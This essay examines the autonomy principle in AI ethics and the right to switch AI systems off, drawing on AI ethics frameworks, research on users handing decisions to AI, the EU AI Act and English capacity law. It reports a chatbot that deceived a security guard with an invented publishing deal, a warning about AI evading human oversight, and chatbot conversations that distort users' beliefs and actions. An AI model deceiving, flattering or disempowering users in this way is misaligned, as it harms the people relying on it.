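# The autonomy principle in AI ethics and the right to switch an AI system off: when overriding a person's decision is justified

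## What the autonomy principle says and where it comes from

Under the autonomy principle in AI ethics, people should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves and which they hand to machines, and they should be able to take back a decision they have handed over. The principle came from medicine, where it protects a patient's right to accept or refuse treatment. Between 2017 and 2019, several expert groups wrote versions of it into their codes for AI. It is also the most obvious ethical reason for giving AI systems an off switch, which here means any way to stop a system or withdraw it from use, from a physical button to cutting off access.

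The principle needs some work before anyone can apply it, as an imagined dispute shows. A woman and a man are sharing a driverless taxi in heavy rain. She thinks the car is going too fast and reaches for the button that makes it pull over. He is due at a hospital in twenty minutes and asks her not to press it. The principle seems to support her, since she only wants to take back a decision she had delegated to a machine. But he had delegated his decision too, and he doesn't want it back. If she presses the button, she overrides the car by replacing its decision with her own, and she also overrides him.

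The question is when anyone may justifiably override a person's decision, and whether the answer changes when a machine, or someone who controls one, does the overriding.

### From medical ethics to AI

Medical ethicists commonly use four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to do harm. These duties are distinct because a doctor who withholds a risky drug may avoid harming the patient and still fail to help. Autonomy is the patient's right to make their own decisions about treatment. Justice concerns how a health system shares out its resources, such as places on an experimental treatment or access to ordinary care.

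Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, carried these four principles over to AI. AI4People was a European initiative with a scientific committee of twelve experts, chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. So many organisations had already published principles for AI that the committee chose to compare existing lists before recommending any policy. It picked six:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2017
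- the Montreal Declaration, in its draft form
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission
- five principles that a House of Lords committee proposed for a British AI code
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

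The six lists contained 47 principles in total, and Floridi and colleagues found that nearly all of this material fitted under the four medical headings. This did not surprise them, because bioethics already deals with new kinds of agents and patients more than any other branch of applied ethics does.

All six lists also included the demand that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them, which didn't fit the first four principles. Floridi and colleagues made this a fifth principle, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. This matters for autonomy because a person can't sensibly decide whether to hand a decision to a machine without some idea of what the machine would do with it.

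The figure of 47 principles deserves less weight than it usually gets. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) left out five of the 23 Asilomar principles because they dealt with research practice, and kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. Asilomar still supplies 18 of the 47, more than a third, so the total depends partly on how finely each group divided its list. The overlap between the lists is real. But Floridi and Cowls concede that all six lists came either from initiatives with a global scope or from Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would gain from the perspectives of other regions.

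### Four wordings of one principle

Floridi and colleagues reported that four of the six documents state the principle of autonomy explicitly. The four wordings protect rather different things.

Under Principle 16 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. To delegate a decision is to hand it to someone or something else while keeping the authority to take it back. The principle does not rule out delegating any particular decision.

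*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposes that nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Floridi and colleagues call this stance narrower, which is true of its subject matter, but it is also stricter. Read alone, the Asilomar principle lets a company choose to have its chatbot lie to customers about refunds, whereas the Lords' wording forbids this.

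The wording closest to a right to switch off comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group starts from people's freedom to set their own standards and live by them. It infers that people need to control and know about AI systems, and then that they have a right to choose "whether, when and how to delegate". It adds that systems have to be transparent and predictable, since otherwise users could not "intervene or terminate them" when they thought this morally necessary. On this account, users need to understand a system well enough to judge when to switch it off, as well as having a working off switch.

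The autonomy principle in the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) changed between the draft and the final version. The draft that Floridi and colleagues quoted called for promoting the autonomy of all human beings and controlling the autonomy of computer systems. After consulting citizens, the organisers, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, expanded the draft's seven values into ten principles. In the final version, the autonomy principle covers only people and calls for increasing their control over their lives and surroundings. It rules out using AI to impose a way of life on anyone, or to make people dependent through attention-capturing techniques. Control over machines moved to a principle of responsibility, which reserves the final decision for a human being whenever a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation,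 but only "where time and circumstance permit". That condition does not apply to the decision to kill, which humans must always make.

"Explicitly stated in four of the six" is therefore a generous count. The Asilomar principle is titled "Human Control" and doesn't contain the word "autonomy". The Lords' sentence uses "autonomous" to describe a power that machines might have. Only the Montreal Declaration and the European Group on Ethics' statement name human autonomy as a principle in its own right. The documents all call for people to stay in charge of machines in some way, but they differ on whether people may give up as much of that control as they like. That difference can easily decide a dispute about an off switch.

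### The two halves of the principle

Floridi and colleagues drew a two-part principle from these wordings. People should promote human autonomy, and the autonomy of machines should be "restricted and made intrinsically reversible", so that a human can take back control, as a pilot does by turning off the autopilot. They compared the two parts to beneficence and non-maleficence, the duties to do good and to guard against harm. They used "meta-autonomy" for the power to decide which decisions to make oneself and which to delegate.

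Floridi and colleagues value human choice for its own sake, at least in significant decisions, and treat the limit on machines as following from that. This priority matters because restricting machines doesn't always help people. In the same article, they compare AI to the washing machine, which freed people, especially women, from drudgery, and they deny that every bit of agency handed to a system is lost to its user. A rule against delegating a task to a machine also restricts the person who wanted to delegate it. This conflict eases when delegation is reversible, because someone who can take back control of a decision later gives up much less by delegating it.

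Floridi and Cowls restated the principle in 2019 with small changes. In the 2018 version, humans should "always retain the power to decide which decisions to take". The 2019 version omits the word "always" and a comparison with patients who lack the mental capacity to decide for themselves. The later article is shorter, and Floridi and Cowls give no reason for either cut, so the cuts are weak evidence of a change of mind. But "always" matters, because if people must always keep this power, taking it from them is never justified, which rules out any case for overriding their decisions.

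The principle then passed into European policy. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, lists respect for human autonomy first among four principles, followed by prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Floridi and Cowls count this as a large-scale adoption of their framework. They also disclose that Floridi belonged to the expert group, so the match between the two texts is not independent evidence that the framework is right.

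The European version adds limits on what machines may do to people, including people who never operated them, whereas most of the earlier wordings dealt with what people delegate to machines. Under the heading *Respect for human autonomy*, the group wrote that AI systems should not unjustifiably "subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". It also wrote that the systems should leave people a meaningful opportunity to choose, and that humans should oversee what the systems do. By including the word "unjustifiably", the group left open that some coercion might be justified, but it did not specify which in that passage.

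### Autonomy in a person and autonomy in a machine

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Carina Prunkl (2023) notes the same looseness across a wider set of policy documents. She points out that some never define autonomy, while others define it in ways that call for quite different measures, such as protecting voters from online manipulation or giving the passenger of a driverless car authority over most of its functions.

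Prunkl understands autonomy as a person's effective capacity for self-governance, meaning the ability to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense their own. She divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that the beliefs and values are the person's own and do not result from manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency requires that the person can act on them, which means having options that make a practical difference to their life.

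Authenticity and agency can be harmed separately. A recommendation system that exploits someone's weak spots may damage their authenticity while leaving every option open to them. A biased algorithm that blocks a patient's access to health care leaves the patient's values intact but takes away the chance to act on them. Threats to agency, according to Prunkl, also include paternalism (well-meant interference against a person's will) and the gradual loss of the ability to decide that may follow when people routinely delegate decisions.

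Agency is easier to check than authenticity, because one can list the options a person has. For authenticity, Prunkl uses a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire or decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. So nobody can establish whether a system manipulates its users just by watching what they do. Someone has to give the users a chance to reflect and then find out whether they stand by their choices.

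An off switch mainly protects agency by giving the user a valuable extra option. It does little for a user whom the system has persuaded never to want it, and a user who presses it because of a false alarm isn't governing herself very well either.

None of this applies to machines, although engineers and officials use the same word for them. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate scheduled for January 2026 quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Autonomous here means able to work without human control or supervision. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy and find it in bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners. Human autonomy includes functional autonomy but also requires the ability to resist an impulse, weigh reasons, and judge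 whether a new goal is worth having. Machines, they argue, get their basic goals from programmers. The European Group on Ethics went further and called the word "autonomy" "somewhat of a misnomer" for any artefact, because in the ethical sense it belongs only to human beings.

If that is right, somebody who switches off a robot vacuum cleaner may owe other people a justification, but owes the vacuum cleaner none. Machine autonomy describes how a system runs and doesn't give it a right to keep running. Laitinen and Sahlgren say only that AI systems are not moral agents "at least currently", but they see no present duty to respect a machine's self-government.

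Laitinen and Sahlgren describe respect for a person's autonomy as a weighty duty that only weightier considerations can override. Its weight depends on what is at stake. Obstructing someone's religion is serious, while making them wait at a red light hardly counts as a violation.

### Who overrides whom

Much of the confusion about off switches comes from treating three situations as one.

In the simplest case, a person overrides a machine. A driver lets a navigation app pick the route, then dislikes the look of a turning and goes another way. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) uses map apps to show how readily people hand over such choices, then asks whether they would let the car choose the destination. As long as the driver is alone and can drive safely, she doesn't need to justify changing her mind, because the app has no plans of its own for her to disrupt.

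Sometimes a machine overrides its user, as when a car brakes to avoid a collision while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. The driver made a decision and the car overrode it, so the duty to respect autonomy applies in full and the override needs a justification. Whoever designed the car or permitted it on the road has to provide one, since a braking system can't give reasons.

In the remaining situation, whoever controls a machine uses it to override other people's choices. Describing the use of AI as delegation obscures this situation more than the others. Suppose a bank's software scores and rejects a loan application, so the applicant can't go ahead with her plan to open a shop. The bank delegated the decision and can take it back, but the applicant ceded nothing. Floridi and colleagues mention automated decisions about credit and parole among the everyday risks of AI, yet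 their account of autonomy begins with a "we" who "willingly cede" power to machines. They acknowledge that the power to decide is unequally distributed across society, and that a small fraction of humanity designs the technology that transforms life for nearly everyone else, but they leave that inequality to the principle of justice.

The same act can belong to more than one of these situations. When the woman in the taxi reaches for the button, she is a user overriding a machine, which is normally her business alone. But while her hand is on the button, she also controls a machine that someone else is relying on to get to hospital.

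## Deciding to delegate and being able to take the decision back

Both passengers in the taxi handed the driving to a machine, and the autonomy principle entitles people who do that to take the decision back. Floridi and colleagues defend this entitlement in a few sentences, which amount to the following argument:

1. Human choice has value in itself, at least when the decision is significant.
2. People may still cede a decision when an overriding reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control.
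3. So people should be able, in principle, to override any delegation.

In their autopilot example, suppose the pilot has let the machine hold height and heading for hours because it does this more steadily than she would. She has given up control of the plane's movements but kept her meta-autonomy, because she can still decide to fly the plane herself.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. If efficacy is a good enough reason to hand over a decision today, it might also justify handing it over permanently, especially if people who take back control tend to make things worse. The argument needs the further premise that the reason for delegating may stop applying. An autopilot may fly better than the pilot until a sensor fails, and then fly much worse. Under meta-autonomy, the person who delegated has to notice this and act on it. This repairs the argument, but makes it depend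 on her noticing. It also assumes that she gains from being free to change her mind, which isn't true of people who bind themselves in advance.

### Whether delegating costs any autonomy

Floridi and colleagues treat delegation as a loss of control that some reason has to outweigh. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, argues that people don't give up autonomy by delegating a task, as long as they do so voluntarily and with informed consent. In her example, Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. John buys what he likes best or, ideally, what he thinks Sarah might like. Nobody forced Sarah to ask him, and she doesn't have to eat what he brings back. Prunkl thinks the same reasoning applies almost unchanged when the task goes to an AI system.

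These positions are closer than they look. Sarah does lose control over what John buys, and if he comes home with sardines, she didn't choose them. But she chose to let him decide, presumably because having the afternoon free mattered more to her than what she ate for dinner. A person can lose control over a task in this way and still be just as self-governing.

The example is an easy case, though. Sarah can leave the sardines in the cupboard, so she can review John's choices before they affect her, whereas the pilot can't review a turn before the autopilot makes it. Sarah also knows John and has a fair idea of what he's likely to buy. Someone who hands a task to an unfamiliar AI system may have consented without being informed in any useful sense.

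Prunkl raises a harder version of the case, in which Sarah has no time to shop and has to ask John, so it's no longer obvious that she delegates voluntarily. Prunkl replies that dependence alone doesn't settle the matter, because everyone already depends on electricity and on other people, and hardly anyone would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. She asks instead whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible, but leaves open how to tell. One plausible test is whether Sarah could stop relying on John without undue hardship. If he is the only person who will ever shop for her, and he knows it, he can buy sardines every week and she will still have to rely on him.

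### Significant decisions and good reasons to cede them

Floridi and colleagues don't define a significant decision. They recommend that the public help work out which tasks and decisions nobody should delegate to AI. That may be a fair way to make public rules, but it doesn't help someone decide what to ask a chatbot.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows a demanding standard for what counts as a big decision from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. On her account, a big decision transforms the person who makes it, is irrevocable, and leaves that person still thinking about the life they didn't choose. Emigrating would usually qualify.

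This standard creates a difficulty for any argument that relies on taking decisions back, because a person can stop delegating to a machine and still be unable to undo what it decided. If someone lets a chatbot decide whether she should resign, and she resigns, she can stop using the chatbot, but that won't get her job back. When a decision can't be undone, people need a chance to approve the machine's choice before anyone carries it out, and an off switch doesn't give them that chance.

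The standard also misses small decisions that add up. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent who never appeared. He later printed more than 500 pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. It is hard to point to one message where he made a big decision, and he could have closed the chat at any time. Ji would distinguish this from "opting", in which a person knowingly faces a life-changing choice. Ullmann-Margalit's term "drifting", for entering a new future through inertia or circumstance, seems closer.

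A more workable test of significance would be how hard the result is to undo and how much the choice depends on the person's own values. It would apply to a series of decisions as well as single ones.

The same test helps with efficacy, which looks like a weak reason to give up something valuable in itself. If being better at a task were always enough, people would have good reason to keep fewer decisions as machines improved. But efficacy means success in reaching a goal, so someone must already have the goal. The pilot has chosen a height and can read it off an instrument, so the autopilot's steadiness is a good reason to let it hold that height. Nobody can say whether a machine is better than Sarah at planning her life without first saying what she wants from her life. Ji similarly complains that research on AI assistants tends to assume the user already has a settled goal or life plan.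 People who face consequential decisions are often still working that out.

Efficacy is also too weak a reason to delegate when one person gains it and another loses control. Sarah doesn't need an overriding reason to delegate her own shopping; disliking supermarkets is enough. A bank that automates its loan decisions to save money has a good reason to cede some of its own work, but the savings don't benefit the applicant who can't open her shop.

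### Which humans hold the power

Prunkl points out in a footnote that it is unclear who the "humans" are in Floridi and Cowls's version of the principle. They could be users, operators, citizens or everybody, and she warns that each answer would place radically different demands on the design and governance of AI systems.

This objection is more serious than its place in a footnote suggests. A hospital might use software to rank patients waiting for a scan. If the principle protects users, the radiologist needs a way to reorder the list. If it protects operators, the hospital's managers need to be able to withdraw the software. Patients would need a way to contest their place in the queue, and citizens would need a legislature or regulator with the power to forbid the system. The hospital could give the radiologist complete control and everyone else none, and still truthfully claim that a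 human can always override the software.

Ji finds a similar gap in research on human oversight. Researchers mostly study whether a judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgement with AI support, and pay less attention to whether the person being assessed can understand and question the result. A perfectly attentive radiologist would meet the standard in most of these studies without giving patients any control of their own, although patients' legal rights are a separate safeguard.

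### What it takes to take back control

Even when the right person holds the power, "overridable in principle" promises her very little. Somebody could stop almost any machine somehow, if only by cutting off its electricity. For the pilot to take back control in practice, all of the following have to be true:

- **Knowledge:** she knows that the autopilot is making a decision, and can tell when it is making a bad one.
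- **Authority:** she may overrule it without asking permission or fearing punishment.
- **Time:** she can act before it's too late to make a difference.
- **Skill:** she can do the task herself, or hand it to someone who can.
- **A working control:** the switch does what it is supposed to do.
- **A safe state:** stopping the system leaves things in a condition that causes no new danger.

Some of these depend more on the situation than on the person. The same pilot using the same switch has much more time to react at cruising altitude than just above the runway.

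Stopping a machine and taking over from it are also different abilities. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) offer engineers a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They count it as a constraint on human autonomy if the person supervising a system can't physically stop it or resume manual control when required, but they note that resuming manual control is sometimes unsafe. Their example is an imaginary robo-taxi service. A passenger might be able to stop the taxi but not drive it, so she needs it to park somewhere safe. A plane can't stop in mid-air, so if the autopilot fails during a flight, safety depends on having a pilot who can still fly the plane.

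Knowing when to intervene may be the hardest condition to meet. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare AI with older machines that give their users recognisable signs of failure. A radiologist operating an MRI scanner can see when a patient fails to hold their breath, knows this will spoil the image, and pauses the scan. Most AI systems don't give such signs. They become less reliable when an input is unlike their training data, but the user often can't tell which inputs those are. An object recognition system may rely too much on colour and mistake another bright yellow object for a banana. Its confidence score may not help, because a tiny change to an image can produce a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

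Users have only a general idea of how reliable the system is. According to Buijsman and colleagues, some therefore trust their own judgement too often and get worse results, while others accept wrong recommendations. Even if the override works perfectly, users have no good way of knowing when to use it.

### When users are happy to hand over the decision

A chatbot should be one of the easiest machines to take a decision back from. The user has authority over her own choices, she can usually take her time, and she can switch the chatbot off by closing the window. If people still delegate more than they would want to on reflection, a better off switch is unlikely to help.

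Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain list Anthropic as their affiliation, so the company was partly studying its own product. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

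One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The category closest to delegation is "action distortion potential", in which users hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In one group of conversations, people asked for complete romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. They seemed to send the messages with few or no changes, and came back for the next instruction.

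Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 such cases daily. The corresponding rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though both were above one in 10,000. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found potential for disempowerment in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

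The researchers found evidence of actual harm even less often, with signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted action in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had drafted, and soon regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. The figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

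Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but it stayed above average where they had apparently come to believe something false. People seem to have liked handing over decisions until they noticed that something had gone wrong, and those with false beliefs often didn't notice. This weakens an argument that relies on the person who delegated to notice problems, and it makes satisfaction a poor measure of efficacy.

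Sharma and colleagues allow for a more favourable reading, in which the ratings may reflect a real and lasting wish to defer. If users understood what they were handing over and would still endorse that wish after reflecting on it, Prunkl's argument about Sarah applies to them and they have lost no autonomy. But we can't distinguish these users from people who will later regret deferring by looking only at ratings made at the time.

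The exact rates, such as the figure of 0.076 per cent, are less certain than the finding that severe cases are rare. The grading model came within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so this is a weak test of how well the model identified severe cases. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users, and the results may not apply to other companies' chatbots.

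### When the skill to take over has faded

Floridi and colleagues warned in 2018 that a loss of skill in fields such as medical diagnosis and aviation could be dangerous if an AI system malfunctioned. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) reported evidence of such a loss among doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Numerous trials had found that doctors detect more adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, with AI assistance. Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors perform without the AI once they have become used to it.

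Researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The study covered more than 1,400 examinations by experienced staff, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point fall as 1.6 to 10.5 points. An analysis that also included the patients' age and sex still linked exposure to AI with 0.69 times the earlier odds of finding an adenoma.

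Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The study can't confirm this because it was observational, and something else that changed over the same months, such as the mix of patients or the workload, might explain some of the fall. The confidence interval is also consistent with either a slight or a large effect. The science news service Scimex reported that the researchers acknowledged the limits of their design and called for further work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), which Buijsman co-wrote, continued the discussion in the same journal that December.

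If the finding holds up, it matters a great deal for off switches, because 22.4 per cent is the detection rate patients get when the AI is off. A hospital might adopt AI because it finds more adenomas, and its doctors might then get worse at finding them unaided. The case for keeping the AI on would then look stronger than before, partly because the doctors' own detection had declined. Doctors would still have a working switch and the authority to use it, but taking the decision back would mean more missed adenomas than it would have at the start.

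There are similar signs in other professions. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to work unaided. Students who lost an AI tool for reviewing each other's work wrote shorter, more generic comments. The student study didn't follow them over the long term, so it is better evidence of dependence on the tool than of lost skill.

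Buijsman and colleagues also distinguish losing a skill from losing confidence in it. Losing confidence may prevent more overrides, because a doctor who doubts her own diagnosis may defer to the machine even when she's right.

Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Buijsman and colleagues think the same may be true of a programmer who can no longer write code alone but writes better code with AI. Both examples assume that the tool will be available. A lost skill matters much more when the person is the backup for the machine, as the doctor and the pilot are. It also matters when the skill is working out what one values, since people need that skill to check whether a machine has served their values. Buijsman and colleagues recommend training that protects the skills people will need, which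 for doctors could mean regular sessions without AI.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written several of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares that list with the conditions for taking back control.

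| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically | How they can recognise a wrong answer that looks normal |
| Authority | They can decide not to use the system, and can disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether they suffer for doing so |
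| Time | No explicit requirement | How long they have to react |
| Skill | They understand the system | Whether they can do the task without it |
| Working control | They can intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | How quickly it must take effect |
| Safe state | The system comes to a halt in a safe state | What counts as safe for the people relying on it |

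Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping a system are different powers. A recruiter may disregard a program's score for a candidate, override a rejection by putting the candidate on the shortlist, or reverse a rejection that has already gone out. If the scores look wrong for all candidates, she may need to stop the program. The power to reverse an output goes further than the power to end a delegation because it applies to decisions the program has already made, although the effects of some decisions can't be undone.

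For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the organisation using the system acts on it. This check suits irrevocable decisions better than a stop button does. But EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

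These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the amendments delay Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 14 is in Section 2. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

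Article 14 also gives a fairly clear answer to Prunkl's question about which humans hold the power. The power belongs to whoever has the job of overseeing the system. The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A job applicant may benefit if the recruiter oversees the program well, but Article 14 gives the applicant no power to stop it.

That relies heavily on the overseer. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, an interviewee named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". He points out that overseers don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

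The colonoscopy study suggests that even a doctor who understands her system's limits and stops it correctly could then miss an adenoma she would have found a year earlier. The AI Act already requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report notes, but a doctor can learn about AI and still get no practice at working without it.

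## Patients who lack capacity and what the comparison shows about AI

If a doctor gets worse at finding adenomas when working without AI, her managers might conclude that she is no longer fit to decide when to switch it off. Floridi and colleagues begin their account of autonomy with medicine's own way of judging whether someone is fit to make a decision.

Floridi and colleagues write that in medicine, autonomy is usually threatened when patients "lack the mental capacity to make decisions in their own best interests", and so surrender it involuntarily. People who adopt AI, by contrast, "willingly cede" some of their power to decide. An unconscious man in an ambulance hasn't agreed to let the paramedics decide for him, but a driver who lets an app choose her route has chosen to delegate that decision. Floridi and colleagues infer that autonomy in AI means balancing the decisions people keep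 against those they delegate.

Later in the article they ask whether humans are the patient receiving AI as a treatment, the doctor prescribing it, or both. They answer that "we" could be either, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. This weakens the first contrast, because only some of these people cede anything willingly. When a bank buys software to score loan applications, the bank is in the doctor's position and the applicant is in the patient's, but nobody has asked for the applicant's consent.

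The words "in their own best interests" also don't fit how English law defines capacity. A patient who has capacity may make a decision that is plainly bad for her, and her doctors have to respect it. If capacity meant the ability to choose what is best for oneself, a machine that chose better than its user would be evidence that the user lacked capacity.

### How doctors and courts judge capacity

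Clinicians often divide capacity into four abilities. For a woman deciding whether to have a heart operation, they are:

- **Understanding:** she can explain what the operation involves and what will probably happen without it.
- **Appreciation:** she accepts that these facts apply to her. Someone who knows that heart failure kills people, but is certain it can't kill him, has understanding without appreciation.
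- **Reasoning:** she can compare the options in the light of what matters to her.
- **Expressing a choice:** she can say or signal what she wants, and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it.

None of these abilities requires her to agree with her surgeon.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs these judgements. Its opening principles require everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or until "all practicable steps" to help her decide have failed. According to the Act's official explanatory notes, such help could include making sure she is somewhere she feels comfortable, or bringing in an expert who can help her express her views.

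Capacity is also specific to the decision. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* tells staff that a person may be unable to decide about complicated finances but still able to decide what to buy at the local shop. Capacity is specific to the time as well, according to Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A patient confused by an infection on Monday may be able to decide on Thursday, so the decision should wait until then if it can.

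The legal test resembles the four abilities but does not match them exactly. Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it and communicating a decision. The test does not list appreciation separately, although appreciation mattered in the case from which much of the modern test comes.

### The man who refused an amputation

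C was 68 and had spent about 30 years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had gone to prison for stabbing his wife, and doctors there diagnosed schizophrenia. He had grandiose delusions, according to an account of the case that University Hospital Southampton produced for its staff. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his right foot. Doctors put his chance of surviving at no more than 15 per cent unless they amputated the leg below the knee. C told them he would rather die with two feet than live with one, The Independent reported.

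C agreed to more conservative treatment, which worked. But the hospital wouldn't promise never to amputate, and there was evidence that the foot would threaten his life again, so he asked the High Court for an injunction. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, divided a decision about treatment into three stages. The patient has to take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to make a choice. C's schizophrenia impaired his general capacity, but nobody had established that he failed to understand the nature, purpose and effects of an amputation. The judge granted an injunction preventing the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent.

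C's refusal was easier to defend than it first sounds, because the amputation itself carried a 15 per cent risk of death. He had also survived despite the odds against him by the time the case reached court. But neither fact decided the case, because he would have had the same capacity when he refused even if the gangrene had killed him within a week.

Some patients with schizophrenia lack the capacity to refuse an amputation. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) describes LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and diabetes who had severe gangrene in her fingers and toes. She opposed surgery and asked her doctors to delay it. The court authorised the surgery in her best interests, which the Act allowed only because she lacked capacity to make that decision. C and LE had the same diagnosis and made similar refusals, but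 the law treated them differently because only C had the capacity to decide.

### The woman who wanted her ventilator switched off

The case closest to a dispute about an off switch is the High Court of Justice's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002). Ms B was 43 and had been head of training and staff development at a hospital. In February 2001 a bleed in her spinal cord paralysed her from the neck down, and she came to depend entirely on a ventilator. Doctors put her chance of breathing without it at less than 1 per cent, and she asked them to switch it off.

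In April, two psychiatrists at the hospital assessed her and found that she had capacity. Staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then one psychiatrist changed her report, the other did the same, and the hospital called off the preparations. In August, an independent psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The hospital accepted this finding but still didn't switch off the ventilator.

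Ms B's doctors couldn't bring themselves to switch off her ventilator. One said she felt she was being asked to kill Ms B, whom the staff had looked after for a year and had come to like. They offered instead to reduce the number of breaths the ventilator gave her over about three weeks, with sedation, and not to increase it again if she struggled. Ms B refused because she expected a slow and painful death. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, thought the plan seemed designed to help the clinicians more than the patient.

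The hospital's best argument came from a spinal surgeon, Mr G. He agreed that Ms B was mentally competent, but doubted that she could make an informed choice before trying rehabilitation, which might take two years. He had known patients who, soon after an injury, asked to die and were later grateful that nobody had acted on the request. The judge accepted that trying rehabilitation was probably excellent advice for most such patients. But she saw that if people had to experience a treatment before they could refuse it, Ms B would have no right to refuse rehabilitation either. By the same reasoning, a software company could require people to try its AI assistant before they could decline it.

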